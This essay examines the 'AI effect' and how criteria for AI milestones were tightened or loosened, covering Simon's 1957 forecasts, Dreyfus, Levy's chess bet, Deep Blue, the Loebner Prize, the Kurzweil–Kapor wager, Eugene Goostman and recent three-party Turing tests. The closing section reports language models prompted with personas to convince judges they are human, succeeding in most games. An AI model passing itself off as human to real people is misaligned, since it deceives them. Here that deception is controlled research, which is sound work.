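# Moved goalposts and the AI effect in judging whether AI milestones were met

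## What the AI effect is, and two ways to move a criterion

The AI effect is the habit of no longer counting a task as a sign of intelligence once machines can do it. People in computing have remarked on it since about 1970, first with checkers and algebra, later with chess and speech recognition, and now with systems that hold a conversation. It matters for judging old forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI). Such a forecast says whether AI will reach a milestone, meaning a particular capability, by some date. Someone later has to resolve the forecast by deciding that it proved true, proved false or cannot be judged. If people change what counts as success after seeing what the machine did, the same forecast can be judged right or wrong. People also revise in the other direction, accepting less than they first asked for and announcing the milestone early.

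### Where the idea comes from

Both believers in the AI effect and doubters quote a passage from *Machines Who Think* (1979) by Pamela McCorduck, a historian of AI. Krašovec (2025), in *The AI effect today*, cites it from the 2004 edition. McCorduck wrote that every time somebody got a computer to play good checkers or solve simple informal problems, "there was a chorus of critics to say, but that's not thinking". Elsewhere in the book she described an "odd paradox" in which other fields absorbed the AI programs that worked, leaving AI researchers with only the unsolved problems. This is a separate observation, because it concerns who gets the credit for a program rather than whether the program thinks.

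Larry Tesler, a computer scientist, had made a similar remark around 1970. Most people know it as "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet", the wording that Douglas Hofstadter attributed to him in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979). Tesler corrected this to "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet" in *CV*, a page on his website. Hofstadter's wording is a joke about a research field, and close to a truism, since the open problems of any field are the ones nobody has solved. Tesler was talking about human pride. He explained that many people define humanity partly by an intelligence they take to be unique, so whatever a machine or an animal can do must be something other than intelligence.

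The third famous version comes from John McCarthy, who gave AI its name: "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI any more." The evidence that he said it is decent but late. Meyer, a former student, reports in the 2011 obituary *John McCarthy* having heard it from him in person, and O'Toole (2024), who traces the saying's history in *Quote*, found no earlier attribution. Raphael's similar joke, that AI is a collective name for problems we cannot yet solve properly by computer, was in print by 1971. Meyer's example is garbage collection, the automatic freeing of memory that a program no longer needs, which was once advanced AI and is now an algorithm that keeps a phone from freezing.

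O'Toole's timeline also contains two anonymous variants from 1982, "If it's useful, it isn't AI" and "If you can understand how it works, it isn't AI", which give different reasons for denying that a program is AI. A program can have either property without the other, so even people who agreed that the effect existed had not settled on its cause.

### Three complaints under one name

McCarthy's complaint is about lost credit, which is a matter of names, budgets and university departments. O'Toole's example is symbolic mathematics. Programs that factor polynomials and find integrals began as AI research, did very well, and ended up in the study of algorithms. The linguist Bender (2026) also separates the work from the AI label. Image processing, planning, theorem proving and similar fields each have their own research community, and these communities keep working on their practical goals through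 the "AI winters", when AI as an overall aim is out of fashion. Work can lose the AI label without anyone changing their mind about intelligence, since few people ever thought, for example, that a program that manages its own memory was thinking.

Tesler's complaint is that people redefine intelligence. *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, by Deni Ellis Béchard (Scientific American, November 2025), is a recent version. It opens with a friend's argument that most people in 1995, shown the AI of 2025, would have called its intelligence humanlike. That may well be true, but people may have been right to change their minds, because in 1995 they could have been wrong about what fluent conversation would prove. Hofstadter took this possibility seriously. In passages reproduced on the quotation site Quotewise, he remarks that each new step towards AI sometimes seems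 merely to reveal "what real intelligence is not", and he calls people historically naive about which abilities, once mechanised, would show that a machine was intelligent. His example is again symbolic integration. Programs already outdid the best people at it in most cases, he says, so if that were enough, AI would already exist.

Krašovec is much less forgiving. He argues that people experience their own intelligence as self-awareness, cannot imagine one without the other, and so deny intelligence to any machine that plainly lacks awareness. He says the denial always comes after the fact, because nobody declares a task unintelligent before a machine has done it. That "always" is too strong. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) quotes Descartes, who had no machine's success to explain away when he wrote in 1637 that machines might do some things as well as people or better,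 but would fail at others and so show that they were not acting through understanding. A sceptical essay in The American Scholar takes a similarly fixed position, starting from the old remark that a computer "can do whatever we know how to order it to perform". On that view, computers will keep doing more as people learn to specify more tasks, but none of it will be thinking. The position may be mistaken, or impossible for any evidence to change, but it has not shifted in response to what machines have achieved.

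Krašovec also concedes more to the critics than he seems to want to. He defines intelligence as the ability to make autonomous decisions that suit an environment the system can sense, and he grants that early AI, which applied preset rules, lacked it. So by his standard the critics were right about many of the programs McCorduck had in mind, and were wrong only once systems that learn from data arrived.

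The remaining complaint is about honesty. A particular person said that machines would not do something, a machine did it, and the person now says that it never counted. The Intrinsic Perspective's *How AI's critics end up serving the AIs* makes this sort of charge against Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of current AI, who had dismissed Google's chatbot LaMDA as a mere spreadsheet for words. According to the essay, Marcus and nearly all other critics have changed the meaning of "intelligent", so that a machine must now reason like people in addition to matching their results. The charge is fair only if Marcus once accepted matching results as enough, rather than asking for humanlike reasoning from the start.

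McCorduck's image of a chorus is misleading here. Suppose one critic thinks mastering checkers would prove intelligence, another thinks mastering chess would, and a third thinks no game could. When a machine masters checkers, the second and third critics object; when it masters chess, the third does. Together they sound like one critic who keeps changing the criterion, though none of them has changed theirs. We can only distinguish this from a critic changing their criterion by using dated statements from named people.

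### The test and what the test was for

In nearly every dispute over whether an AI milestone was met, people confuse two questions. The first is whether the machine met the stated criterion, which is the test as the forecaster originally worded it. The second is whether meeting that criterion shows the target ability, which is the broader ability the test was supposed to demonstrate.

Suppose Ana predicts in 2020 that no program will score 80 percent on the written exam for a driving licence before 2026, because the exam requires an understanding of traffic. In 2025 a program scores 87.5 percent, and Ana replies that it would also have to drive across town. She is tightening the criterion, which means demanding more than she first stated once the result is known or near. Now suppose the program scores only 74 percent. Ben, who had predicted success, says this is close enough, or leaves out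 the questions with pictures and recalculates the score. He is loosening the criterion, which means accepting less than the stated test in order to count the milestone as met.

In the version where the program passes, Ana's forecast was false, and nothing she says about driving across town changes that. She may still have a good point about the target ability. Perhaps the licensing office publishes all its questions and the program had stored them. Then Ana has learned that the exam was a poor test of understanding, but her forecast was still false.

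A criterion also has more moving parts than its wording suggests. Hernández-Orallo (2016), in *AI Evaluation*, writes the usual average score of a system π as

Φ(π, M, p) = Σ p(μ) · E[R(π, μ)]

where M is the set of tasks, R(π, μ) is the system's result on a single task μ, E is the expected value, since results may vary from run to run, and p(μ) is the weight of that task in the total. Say that Ana's program gets 95 percent of the routine questions right and 20 percent of the unusual ones. If routine questions make up nine tenths of the exam, the score is 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 20 = 87.5. If the two kinds count equally, it is 57.5. Hernández-Orallo also lists worst-case scoring, under which the system is only as good as its weakest result, here 20. All three numbers describe the same program and the same answers, and someone could switch between them without changing a word of "the program passed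 the driving exam". He notes one common way for this to happen in research: a team that picks the problems for testing its own method may be reporting something near its best case.

### Why a passed test may show little

Hernández-Orallo traces the problem to how the field defines itself. McCarthy defined AI as the making of intelligent machines. Marvin Minsky, another founder, defined it as making machines perform tasks that would require intelligence "if done by" humans, and most research follows this more practical definition. But a task that requires intelligence from a person may not require it from a machine that does the task differently. Hernández-Orallo therefore calls it an anomaly that AI systems solve these tasks "without featuring intelligence". A system built for one job often does it more predictably than a person would, and he counts this among the reasons for AI's success.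 He also thinks it would be unfair to deny that some systems, especially those that learn, show some intelligent behaviour. But he wants specialised systems judged by tasks and general ones by abilities, including the ability to learn what they cannot yet do. When a system has a great deal of built-in knowledge, he says, the test really evaluates its designers. In his view, the research team, using a powerful computer, beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997.

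Chollet, then a researcher at Google, turned this into a direct reply to McCorduck. No one is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it using a general capacity for learning. That is why a strong player strikes us as intelligent and why we expect the same person to manage other hard things. A machine's skill may come from an entirely different process, in which case we can't infer a general capacity for learning from the skill. Chollet separates skill at a task from the ability to acquire skills, and reserves the word "intelligence" for the second.

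Chollet then describes two ways a system can gain skill without that ability. One is prior knowledge. In the 1960s a program called ANALOGY solved geometric puzzles like those in intelligence tests, but its programmer had worked out how to solve them and written the solution into the code. The other is training data. Chollet imagines a large table that lists situations from a video game with a good move for each. The system handles a new situation by looking up the nearest one in the table. With enough entries it could master any game that can generate unlimited examples, but it would be no better prepared for the next game. His real example is OpenAI Five, which learned the team game Dota 2 from 45,000 years' worth of play. It beat top players in a version restricted to 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. When OpenAI let the public play against it, it took only days for players who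 were not champions to find reliable ways to win.

This is a strong reason not to infer a broad ability from a narrow success, but people sometimes take it to show more than it does. It doesn't change whether the stated criterion was met. If the forecast was that no program would beat the champions at Dota 2 under those restrictions, the forecast failed, however much training the program needed. It also doesn't prove that a given machine lacks the target ability, only that the score doesn't settle the question. Chollet classed the neural networks of 2019 as close relatives of his lookup table, but he was judging the systems of that year and allowed that later ones might generalise better.

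Chollet concludes that skill at a single task doesn't demonstrate intelligence, unless the task is itself to acquire new skills across a broad range. If so, most of the famous milestones were bad tests from the start, and critics could have said so at the time. A critic who raises this argument only after a machine passes a test can raise it again each time a machine passes another. Chollet at least committed himself to a test by publishing one in the same paper.

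He also concedes that task performance is a good measure when people only want the task done. Someone who needs a letter translated, for example, does not care how the program does it.

### Lowered goals

*Human-Level Intelligence or Animal-Like Abilities?* (Darwiche, 2017) describes goalposts moving the other way in translation. Darwiche, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, gives three reasons for the sudden success of neural networks. The two familiar ones are that researchers had got better at fitting functions to data, thanks to more data, faster computers and better statistics, and that they had found a class of useful problems simple enough for this to work. The third is that the field had changed its measures of success, which he thought had gone largely unnoticed, especially by younger researchers.

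Early researchers measured how far a translation program fell short of 100 percent. They had intelligence work in mind, where a wrong sentence could set off a political crisis, and they compared programs with human translators, for instance by translating a sentence from English into Russian and back. By 2017 nearly all machine translation served the web, where, Darwiche argued, people in effect measured how far a program had risen above 0 percent. A reader who knows no French is helped by any translation that conveys what a French page is about, which specialists called "gist translation". Darwiche saw the same standard in speech recognition, where a phone system that fails to understand a caller can pass the call to a human operator, and in image search, where someone looking for cats can tolerate an occasional dog.

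Darwiche gives this as an insider's account and cites no figures for how far the requirements fell. His remarks on what translation programs could not do also describe 2017. But his claim about the yardstick doesn't depend on those figures or on what the programs can do now. It also differs from the charge against Ben in the driving example, because nobody in Darwiche's story rewrote a forecast to win an argument. Companies built software for a new use that required less. Darwiche calls the change "enabling and positive", and objects only when people mistake success at the easier task for success at the original one, as he thought they were doing when they spoke of human-level intelligence. On his account, a 1960 forecast of good machine translation by 2017 would have been right by the standard of the web and wrong by the round trip through Russian, even with the same software.

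## Chess: from the 1957 forecasts to Deep Blue

On 14 November 1957 Herbert Simon gave a banquet speech in Pittsburgh to the Operations Research Society of America. Simon was a social scientist who had recently helped to write the Logic Theorist, one of the first AI programs, and he had prepared the speech with his collaborator Allen Newell. It appeared the next year under both names, as Simon and Newell (1958), *Heuristic Problem Solving*. Simon told his audience that there were already machines "that think, that learn and that create", and he made four forecasts for the next ten years:

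1. A digital computer would be "the world's chess champion, unless the rules bar it from competition".
2. A digital computer would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem".
3. A digital computer would write music "accepted by critics as possessing considerable aesthetic value".
4. Psychologists would express most of their theories as computer programs, or as qualitative descriptions of what such programs are like.

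When the ten years ended in November 1967, the best chess program played like a weak club member and no computer had proved an important new theorem, so the first two forecasts were false. The chess forecast was not met until 1997, and the theorem forecast has no agreed date of success. One early candidate is the Robbins conjecture, a question in algebra from the 1930s that William McCune's program EQP settled in 1996. But people had posed the question, so EQP proved the theorem without discovering it. AI systems have since proved much more important theorems.

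The music forecast is hard to resolve because Simon didn't say which critics, or how many. *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes his remark that a computer at the University of Illinois already composed music, which "a competent judge" had told him was aesthetically interesting. On a generous reading, the forecast was nearly true when he made it. Whether the psychology forecast came true depends on what counts as a theory. Simon regarded programs that simulate thinking as psychological theories in the full sense, which Gigerenzer and Goldstein call a bold claim for almost anyone else. Even Hubert Dreyfus, the philosopher who became his harshest critic, had granted by 1972 that this forecast had partly come true, though he doubted that it was an achievement.

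### The geometry proof

Simon's wording loosened within a year. When he, Newell and their colleague Cliff Shaw restated the forecasts in 1958, they dropped the word "new" and required only an important theorem. The music had to be "regarded as aesthetically significant", with no mention of critics. The changes were probably shorthand, but an old theorem would satisfy only the 1958 version.

Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, complained that people were exaggerating progress towards the theorem forecast. His example was a book review in which W. Ross Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics, reported that Herbert Gelernter's program had found a new proof of the *pons asinorum* that the greatest mathematicians of two thousand years had missed. Dreyfus pointed out that this theorem, which states that the angles at the base of an isosceles triangle are equal, is taught in school,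 and that historians credit the "new" proof to Pappus, around AD 300.

Unlike the usual school proof, which adds a line down the middle of the triangle, the other proof adds no lines. We compare a triangle ABC, in which AB = AC, with the same triangle read as ACB. Side AB matches side AC, the angle at A matches itself, and AC matches AB. The two triangles are therefore congruent, so the angle at B equals the angle at C.

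Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where Dreyfus also taught, replied in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (Papert, 1968). He traced the proof to a summer meeting in 1956, where Marvin Minsky proposed some rules for a geometry program that nobody had written yet. Working through the rules by hand led to the proof, but as the story spread, people described the rules as a program, and then as a computer that had invented a proof. Gelernter later built a program on Minsky's rules that solved harder problems, but his papers never mention the *pons asinorum*.

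So the example failed the stated criterion in every respect. The theorem and the proof were both old, no computer took part, and all of it happened a year before the forecast. But Papert was also right that Ashby had never offered it as progress on Simon's forecast. Dreyfus made that connection. Ashby did make the rash claim that the proof settled forever whether a machine could produce something new, but he also called it very simple, in a sentence that Dreyfus left out. Dreyfus had a better example in Gelernter himself, who wrote in 1960 that hardly an expert would dispute that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years, which did not happen.

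The story has kept changing. In Distillations' *Thinking Machines*, a journal rejects a proof by the Logic Theorist because it proves the theorem about isosceles triangles. But the Logic Theorist worked on symbolic logic, not geometry.

### Simon's defence

Simon never gave up the forecasts. When a computer scientist wrote to ask where he had published them, he replied that they were "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and that in the same position he would make them again, for the same reasons (Rapaport and Simon, 1998, *citation needed for your prediction about chess*). In the obituary *Herbert A. Simon (1916–2001)*, Gobet recalls that Simon saw the 1997 chess result as a vindication and was quick to call thirty years instead of ten a small error. The match actually came nearly forty years after the speech, almost four times as long as he had forecast.

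This defence keeps the predicted event but drops the deadline. Simon was certainly right to disagree with anyone who said a computer would never beat the champion, and his view was worth stating in 1957. A chess-playing colleague, quoted in the Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon*, remembers laughing at the forecast because he "knew too much about chess". But each of the four forecasts began with the words "within ten years", and without them the chess forecast could be wrong only if no computer ever beat the champion. In 1966 Papert offered an even looser defence. He called the chess forecast a reasonable statement of what researchers saw as "a possible goal for the near future", which could not be proved wrong by a failure to reach that goal.

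### What Dreyfus predicted

The story of Dreyfus and computer chess is usually told as a joke against him. In 1965 he wrote, "Still no chess program can play even amateur chess," and reported that Newell, Shaw and Simon's program had lost to a ten-year-old novice in 1960. In 1967 Papert arranged for him to play Mac Hack, Richard Greenblatt's new program at MIT, and Dreyfus lost badly. A computing newsletter printed the game with his sentence about amateur chess as its only comment. Dreyfus protested that he had been describing the programs of 1965 and had not made a prediction.

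Dreyfus was right about that sentence. It appears in a survey of the field as it then stood, and Newell, Shaw and Simon had called the leading programs mediocre. But both his admirers and his opponents turned it into a forecast. A magazine item from the end of the decade covered by Simon's forecast, reposted as *No Computer Developed In The Intervening Years Has Failed To Play A Stupid Game*, praised Dreyfus for showing that computers "can't, and won't" do what Simon had promised. *MacHack Attack*, a much later account, attributes to him the claim that no program could defeat a ten-year-old.

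The same paper does make a real forecast about chess, though, and a stronger one. Dreyfus thought that chess players first "zero in" on a promising part of the board, noticing for example that a rook is undefended without checking every piece in turn, and then "count out" the possible moves from there. He thought computers could do only the counting. A program also has to judge whether a piece is in danger, which depends on the rest of the position, which in turn depends on which other pieces are in danger. Dreyfus argued that if the programmer cuts this circle short, the play will be crude, and if not, the program will never finish. He therefore placed chess among the activities in which significant progress "must await computers of an entirely different sort".

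Dreyfus gave no date and didn't say what would count as significant. Papert saw that this left him with a problem whether or not Mac Hack was a significant development. If it was not, Dreyfus's limit lay above the level of most human players, and machines might still reach ordinary human competence at many things. If it was, his way of finding the limit had already failed. Mac Hack scored only half a point from five games in a tournament in January 1967. According to ChessBase, its best later results were a draw with a player rated 1880 and a win over one rated 1720, both good amateurs. Dreyfus could reasonably have answered that this was not yet significant, but he could no longer say so after a digital computer beat the world's best player in 1997.

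Dreyfus wrongly assumed that crude judgement of positions must produce crude play. A program that looks far enough ahead can play superbly even if it evaluates the positions it reaches fairly crudely. Dreyfus had some evidence of this, since he noted that programs without human rules of thumb had so far done as well as programs with them, or better. Few people remember that he also wrote, correctly, that a player who could zero in on a position and leave the counting to a machine would be "a formidable opponent". In 1998, according to Distillations, Garry Kasparov introduced a form of chess in which people played with computer help.

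### Levy's bet

David Levy, a Scottish chess champion, made a sceptical forecast that left much less room for argument. At a meeting in Edinburgh in August 1968, he bet John McCarthy and Donald Michie, two leading AI researchers, that no computer program would beat him in a match within ten years. Others, including Papert, joined later, and the stakes rose to £1,250. According to Dreyfus, Michie wrote that October that machines could already play chess "at championship level". That phrase was open to dispute, but it had no bearing on the bet, which required a program to beat Levy in a match.

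In 1978 Levy played Chess 4.7, the strongest program of the day, and won by 3½ to 1½. The program won one game, so he would have lost the bet if it had covered single games rather than a match. The ten-year deadline also mattered, because Deep Thought, the forerunner of IBM's Deep Blue, beat him 4–0 eleven years later. The bet's terms didn't mention thinking, so nobody had to decide what the result implied about it.

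### Hofstadter changes his mind

Douglas Hofstadter explicitly tied chess to general intelligence. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), he wrote that programs might come to beat anyone at chess, but that they would not be only chess players. They would have general intelligence and be as temperamental as people. Such a program might turn down a game, saying that it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry.

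In February 1996 Deep Blue won a game against Kasparov but lost the match. Hofstadter told The New York Times, "My God, I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't." He added that Kasparov might still be a deep thinker, but that a machine could bypass deep thinking in chess, as an aeroplane flies without flapping its wings.

Hofstadter was giving up a belief he had put in print, although out of context his statement sounds like a perfect example of the AI effect, in which people stop thinking that chess requires thought once a machine plays it well. His forecast rested on the claim that any program able to beat everyone at chess must be generally intelligent. If Deep Blue could beat everyone, then either it was generally intelligent or the claim was false. There was plenty of evidence against the claim apart from the result of the game, since Deep Blue could not talk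 about poetry or do anything else except play chess. Keeping the old criterion would have meant crediting it with abilities it clearly lacked.

He also took chess off the list of things that show intelligence, so in that sense the goalpost moved. But he stated his earlier belief, said it was wrong, and let the forecast count against him. He did so more than a year before Deep Blue won a match, when he could still have pointed to Kasparov's victory. It is a little surprising that he had to correct himself, since in the same book he had warned against assuming that mechanising a particular ability would prove a machine intelligent.

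### Deep Blue

On 11 May 1997 Deep Blue beat Kasparov in the last of six games and took the match 3½ to 2½. Whether this met Simon's criterion depends on how strictly one reads "champion". A mailing-list post from that October, *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, said that the forecast had "arguably" come true, although no major chess organisation recognised the match as being for the world title. (Kasparov had broken with the international federation in 1993, and Anatoly Karpov held its title.) Crocker (1997) replied that he wanted to wait a few more years. He argued that IBM had tuned the machine to beat Kasparov in particular and that it would probably not have got through the qualifying rounds for the championship.

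Simon's literal wording supported Crocker. But it also made an exception if the rules barred computers from competing, and only people compete for the world championship. Read strictly, the forecast failed in 1967, and it may never be possible to judge whether it came true later. The fair question for 1997 is whether a computer could beat the best human player in a serious match, and Deep Blue had just done so.

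The machine's method caused more argument. Seirawan, Simon and Munakata (1997), in *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue*, offered two views, one from the grandmaster Yasser Seirawan and the other from Simon with the computer scientist Toshinori Munakata. Seirawan credited "brute calculating ability", at 200 million positions a second. Simon and Munakata gave most of the credit for the machine's improvement since 1996 to chess knowledge. Deep Blue had doubled its speed in that year, but each further move by either side multiplied the positions it had to search by about four or five, even after it had discarded unpromising lines. Doubling the speed therefore let it look ahead by only

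log 2 / log 4 = 0.5, or log 2 / log 5 ≈ 0.43

of a single move by one side. That was far too little to explain how much better it played, so they pointed to its larger library of openings and its ability to value pieces differently in different kinds of position.

This is a good argument about the improvement, but it doesn't explain the machine's overall strength. By Simon and Munakata's own figures, Deep Blue examined about 18 billion positions in the three minutes it had for an average move, while a human player almost certainly never considered more than 1,000 lines, a ratio of at least 18 million to one. Simon seems to have felt this too, since Gobet remembers him as disappointed that brute force had succeeded rather than the selective, humanlike search he had spent his career studying.

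In *Science* in June 1997, McCarthy gave related reasons for being disappointed. The Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod had called chess the fruit fly of artificial intelligence, meaning a simple case in which to study something general. McCarthy wrote that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent the years since 1910 breeding fruit flies for racing. He thought competition and commercial interest had crowded out the science, and he took the huge amount of computing Deep Blue needed as a measure of how little anyone yet understood about intelligence.

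McCarthy is remembered for complaining that people stop calling a program AI as soon as it works, yet he gave little credit to Deep Blue, which did work. He didn't dispute the result, but he complained that the field had reached the milestone without learning what he had hoped it would learn on the way. His 1968 bet against Levy, though, had set no condition on how the winning program should think. IBM didn't claim the credit for AI either. Simon and Munakata noticed that the company avoided the term and talked almost entirely about its parallel processor.

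### Who had doubted chess before 1997

Newell, Shaw and Simon already expected chess to reveal something general about intelligence in 1958, when they wrote that with a successful chess machine "one would seem to have penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". Luke Muehlhauser's survey of old forecasts, quoted in *Chess as THE prototypical problem for AI* (2022), suggests that hopes for computer chess may have encouraged some of the wider optimism of the 1960s.

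Some people doubted in advance what a chess victory would prove, and not all of them were sceptics about AI. By 1965 Arthur Samuel's checkers program had beaten a former Connecticut champion without imitating human thinking. Papert wrote in January 1968 that the great scientific value of Samuel's work was to show that a very simple algorithm could sometimes get the same results as the "intuitive" human mind. He left open whether this was peculiar to checkers, but his point gave readers reason to ask the same question about chess. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle argued that running a program could never amount to understanding, whether the program played chess or did anything else. Simon said in an interview with Stewart (1994), *Herbert A. Simon*, that a program sheds light on the human mind only if researchers test how it gets its results as well as what it achieves. Dreyfus, by contrast,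 thought that good chess did require a human kind of thinking, and that computers would struggle with it for that reason.

Many others commented only after the match. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (1997), written within days of it, the computer scientist Drew McDermott noticed "a lot of people rushing to assure us" that the machine was not intelligent. He admitted that a year earlier he had told his students that computers would need many more years to challenge the best players. He used Hofstadter's comparison for the opposite purpose, writing that to deny that Deep Blue thinks about chess is like denying that an aeroplane flies because it doesn't flap its wings. The papers at AAAI's 1997 workshop *Deep Blue Versus Kasparov* included "Does Deep Blue use AI?" and "Chess Isn't Tough Enough".

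A late objection to chess as a sign of general intelligence could still be right, because some of the evidence also arrived late. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber, 2011) recalls that researchers used to expect serious progress in chess to yield techniques for real-world problems, and answers "well, no". Nobody could have checked that before strong chess programs existed. A researcher who had shared the hope and then saw it fail had a good reason to stop treating chess as a sign of general intelligence. But the paper also reports that chess, arithmetic and theorem proving fell out of use as signs of intelligence because machines had overtaken people at them, which does not by itself justify dropping them.

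Of the people named here, Seirawan comes closest to showing the pure AI effect. He had expected Kasparov to win easily and was stunned when Kasparov lost. Yet in one short article after the match, he called chess "the sternest test of our mental faculties" and computers "really quite dumb". Both statements can be true if a test that works on people doesn't work on machines, as Chollet argued in 2019, but Seirawan didn't make that argument.

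## The Turing test and the Winograd sentences proposed to replace it

A chess program can beat everyone in the world and be unable to do anything else. Conversation looked like a better test because it can turn to any subject. The mathematician Alan Turing had proposed it seven years before Simon's speech, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950). He started from a parlour game in which a man and a woman sit out of sight and type answers to an interrogator, who has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. He meant this question to replace "Can machines think?", which he considered too meaningless to discuss.

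### Turing's two forecasts

Turing's forecast comes later in the paper and sets a lower standard. He believed that "in about fifty years' time" people would be able to program computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ to play the game so well that "an average interrogator will not have more than 70 per ..." of identifying the players correctly "after five minutes of questioning". In other words, he predicted that the machine would fool the judge at least 30 percent of the time. A judge who guessed at random would be wrong 50 percent of the time, so the forecast allows for judges who do much better than guessing. Turing never called this passing, but much of the later confusion comes from people treating the 30 percent success rate as if it were the paper's other standard, equality with a human player.

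In the same paragraph, Turing also predicted that by the end of the century, educated opinion and the use of words would have changed so much that one could speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". In effect, he predicted that there would be no AI effect, since people would extend the word "thinking" to machines as the machines improved. That prediction had not come true by 2000, and people still dispute the claim that machines think.

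Turing allowed the machine a good deal of trickery. In his sample dialogue, the witness declines to write a sonnet ("I never could write poetry"), then takes thirty seconds to add two numbers and gives a total that is wrong by 100. He also saw that a machine might fail because it thought very differently from a human. He called this a very strong objection, but thought it would not matter if a machine could play the game well.

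### The Loebner medals

The Loebner Prize ran the test as a regular contest from 1991. The most humanlike program entered each time won a bronze medal. The organisers reserved a silver medal for a program that passed a test in text alone, and a gold for one that could also handle sound and pictures. They changed the length of the conversations and the number of judges over the years. Winning bronze showed only that a program had done better than the other entrants, so it was not evidence for or against Turing's forecast. Nobody won silver or gold, and the contest lapsed after 2019.

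Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts and later resolves the questions, asked *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021). Five people answered, with a median date of July 2031. Metaculus resolved the question as ambiguous in March 2025, probably because nobody was left to award the medal. The question asked what the organisers would do, so a program good enough to deserve silver could no longer win it, and the lack of a winner was no longer evidence that programs were too weak. Nobody had changed the standard for passing, but the test was no longer held. Forecasters still used its name. By December 2024, 791 people had answered Metaculus' *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?*, and they put the chance at 60 percent.

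### A strict version and a loose one

The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor spent months writing rules that would leave less to chance. Kurzweil bet that a computer would pass by the end of 2029 and Kapor bet that none would, with $20,000 going to a charity of the winner's choice. Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, gives the procedure. Three judges each interview four candidates, one computer and three people, for two hours apiece, which comes to 24 hours of conversation. Each judge then says whether each candidate is human or machine, and ranks the four from least to most human. The computer has to meet two conditions:

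1. At least two of the three judges take it for a human.
2. Its median rank equals or beats that of at least two of the three people.

Even a program that the judges couldn't distinguish from the people would meet the second condition only somewhat more than half the time. It has to finish in the top half of four, and its place in the ranking would be a matter of luck. Its chance is better than half because ties count in its favour.

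Each session consists of at least three trials with separate interviews and votes, but the rules don't specify how many trials the computer has to pass. A committee must settle such details, with one member for each side and a third chosen by those two. The two men, or the committee if either is unavailable, may also amend any rules that prove unfair, unworkable, inconsistent, or contrary to Turing's intent. People may well argue about the criterion in 2029, but the two men agreed in advance on who would decide.

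Kurzweil and Kapor also agreed on what a pass would mean. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* quotes Kurzweil's view that a pass would indicate "intelligence indistinguishable from that of biological humans". Kapor's *Why I Think I Will Win* (2002) requires a computer to communicate on any subject at least as competently as a person. Kapor expected computers to fail because they lacked human experiences and emotions.

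In June 2014 the University of Reading announced that Eugene Goostman had become the first program to pass the Turing test. The program posed as a 13-year-old boy who spoke English as a second language. It fooled 33 percent of the judges in five-minute conversations, and the organisers required 30 percent for a pass. The Daily Dot wrote that Kurzweil had been right about the test and asked whether Kapor now owed him $20,000.

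In *My view on the chatbot claiming to pass the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2014), Kurzweil called the congratulations he received premature. Kevin Warwick, the Reading professor who announced the result, had stressed that the conversations were unrestricted. Kurzweil replied that pretending to be a foreign child is in effect a restriction, and that it is easy to fool naive judges for five minutes. When he talked to the program himself, it couldn't tell him how many marbles were in a bowl after he added two to the two already there, and it kept asking where he lived after he had answered.

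Neither of Kurzweil's general objections follows from Turing's text. The five minutes come from Turing's own forecast, and Turing let witnesses say whatever they liked about themselves. Kurzweil's bet also allows the computer to invent a life story, so a program could claim to be thirteen under those rules. Two hours of questions would probably have exposed Goostman, though. Still, Kurzweil was applying a standard he had published twelve years earlier, and against his own interest, so nobody could fairly accuse him of moving the goalposts.

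The objection about repetition is better, and Turing raised it himself. Gonçalves (2024), in *Passed the Turing Test*, quotes him as saying in 1951 that an elaborate machine might do well on any range of tests and still prove little. It would keep repeating one kind of error, unable to correct itself, and this would reveal what it was. Turing wanted a machine that learned from experience, and thought it would be "a gross form of cheating" for its makers to steer its education towards a structure they had planned.

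Goostman did reach the number in Turing's forecast, fourteen years late, but Reading loosened the standard by announcing this as a pass of "Alan Turing's test". The judges had still been right two times out of three, so the program had not come close to equality with a person. The persona loosened the standard further, because a confused foreign child has an excuse for getting almost anything wrong, whereas Turing's witness dodged only one question, about poetry.

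### Jones and Bergen's experiment

Language models, which learn to produce text from enormous amounts of human writing, made the test worth running again. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones, Rathi and colleagues, 2025) used a simplified version in which the judge talks to one partner for five minutes and decides whether it is human. Judges took OpenAI's GPT-4 for a human 54 percent of the time. But a judge with only one partner has nobody to compare it with, and may be inclined to call everyone human.

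Jones and Bergen removed that problem in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), whose first results came out in 2025. A judge chatted with a person and a machine at the same time on a split screen for up to five minutes, then had to choose which was the human. The judges and human witnesses were 126 psychology undergraduates in San Diego and 158 paid online workers, who played 1,023 games. In a later experiment, 205 online workers played fifteen-minute games. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so Jones and Bergen used GPT-5.

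The researchers included ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple rules, as a check on the judges. The other models received either plain or persona instructions. The plain instructions told the model that it was in a Turing test and should convince the judge it was human, and gave it useful facts such as recent news. The persona instructions also told it to act as an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. The scores below are the percentage of games in which the judge picked the machine as the human.

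| System | Undergraduates, 5 min | Online workers, 5 min | Online workers, 15 min |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, persona | – | – | 59.3 |
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69.2 | 75.5 | – |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona | 45.4 | 64.7 | 55.6 |
| GPT-4.5, plain | 27.7 | 42.1 | – |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, plain | 26.4 | 47.1 | – |
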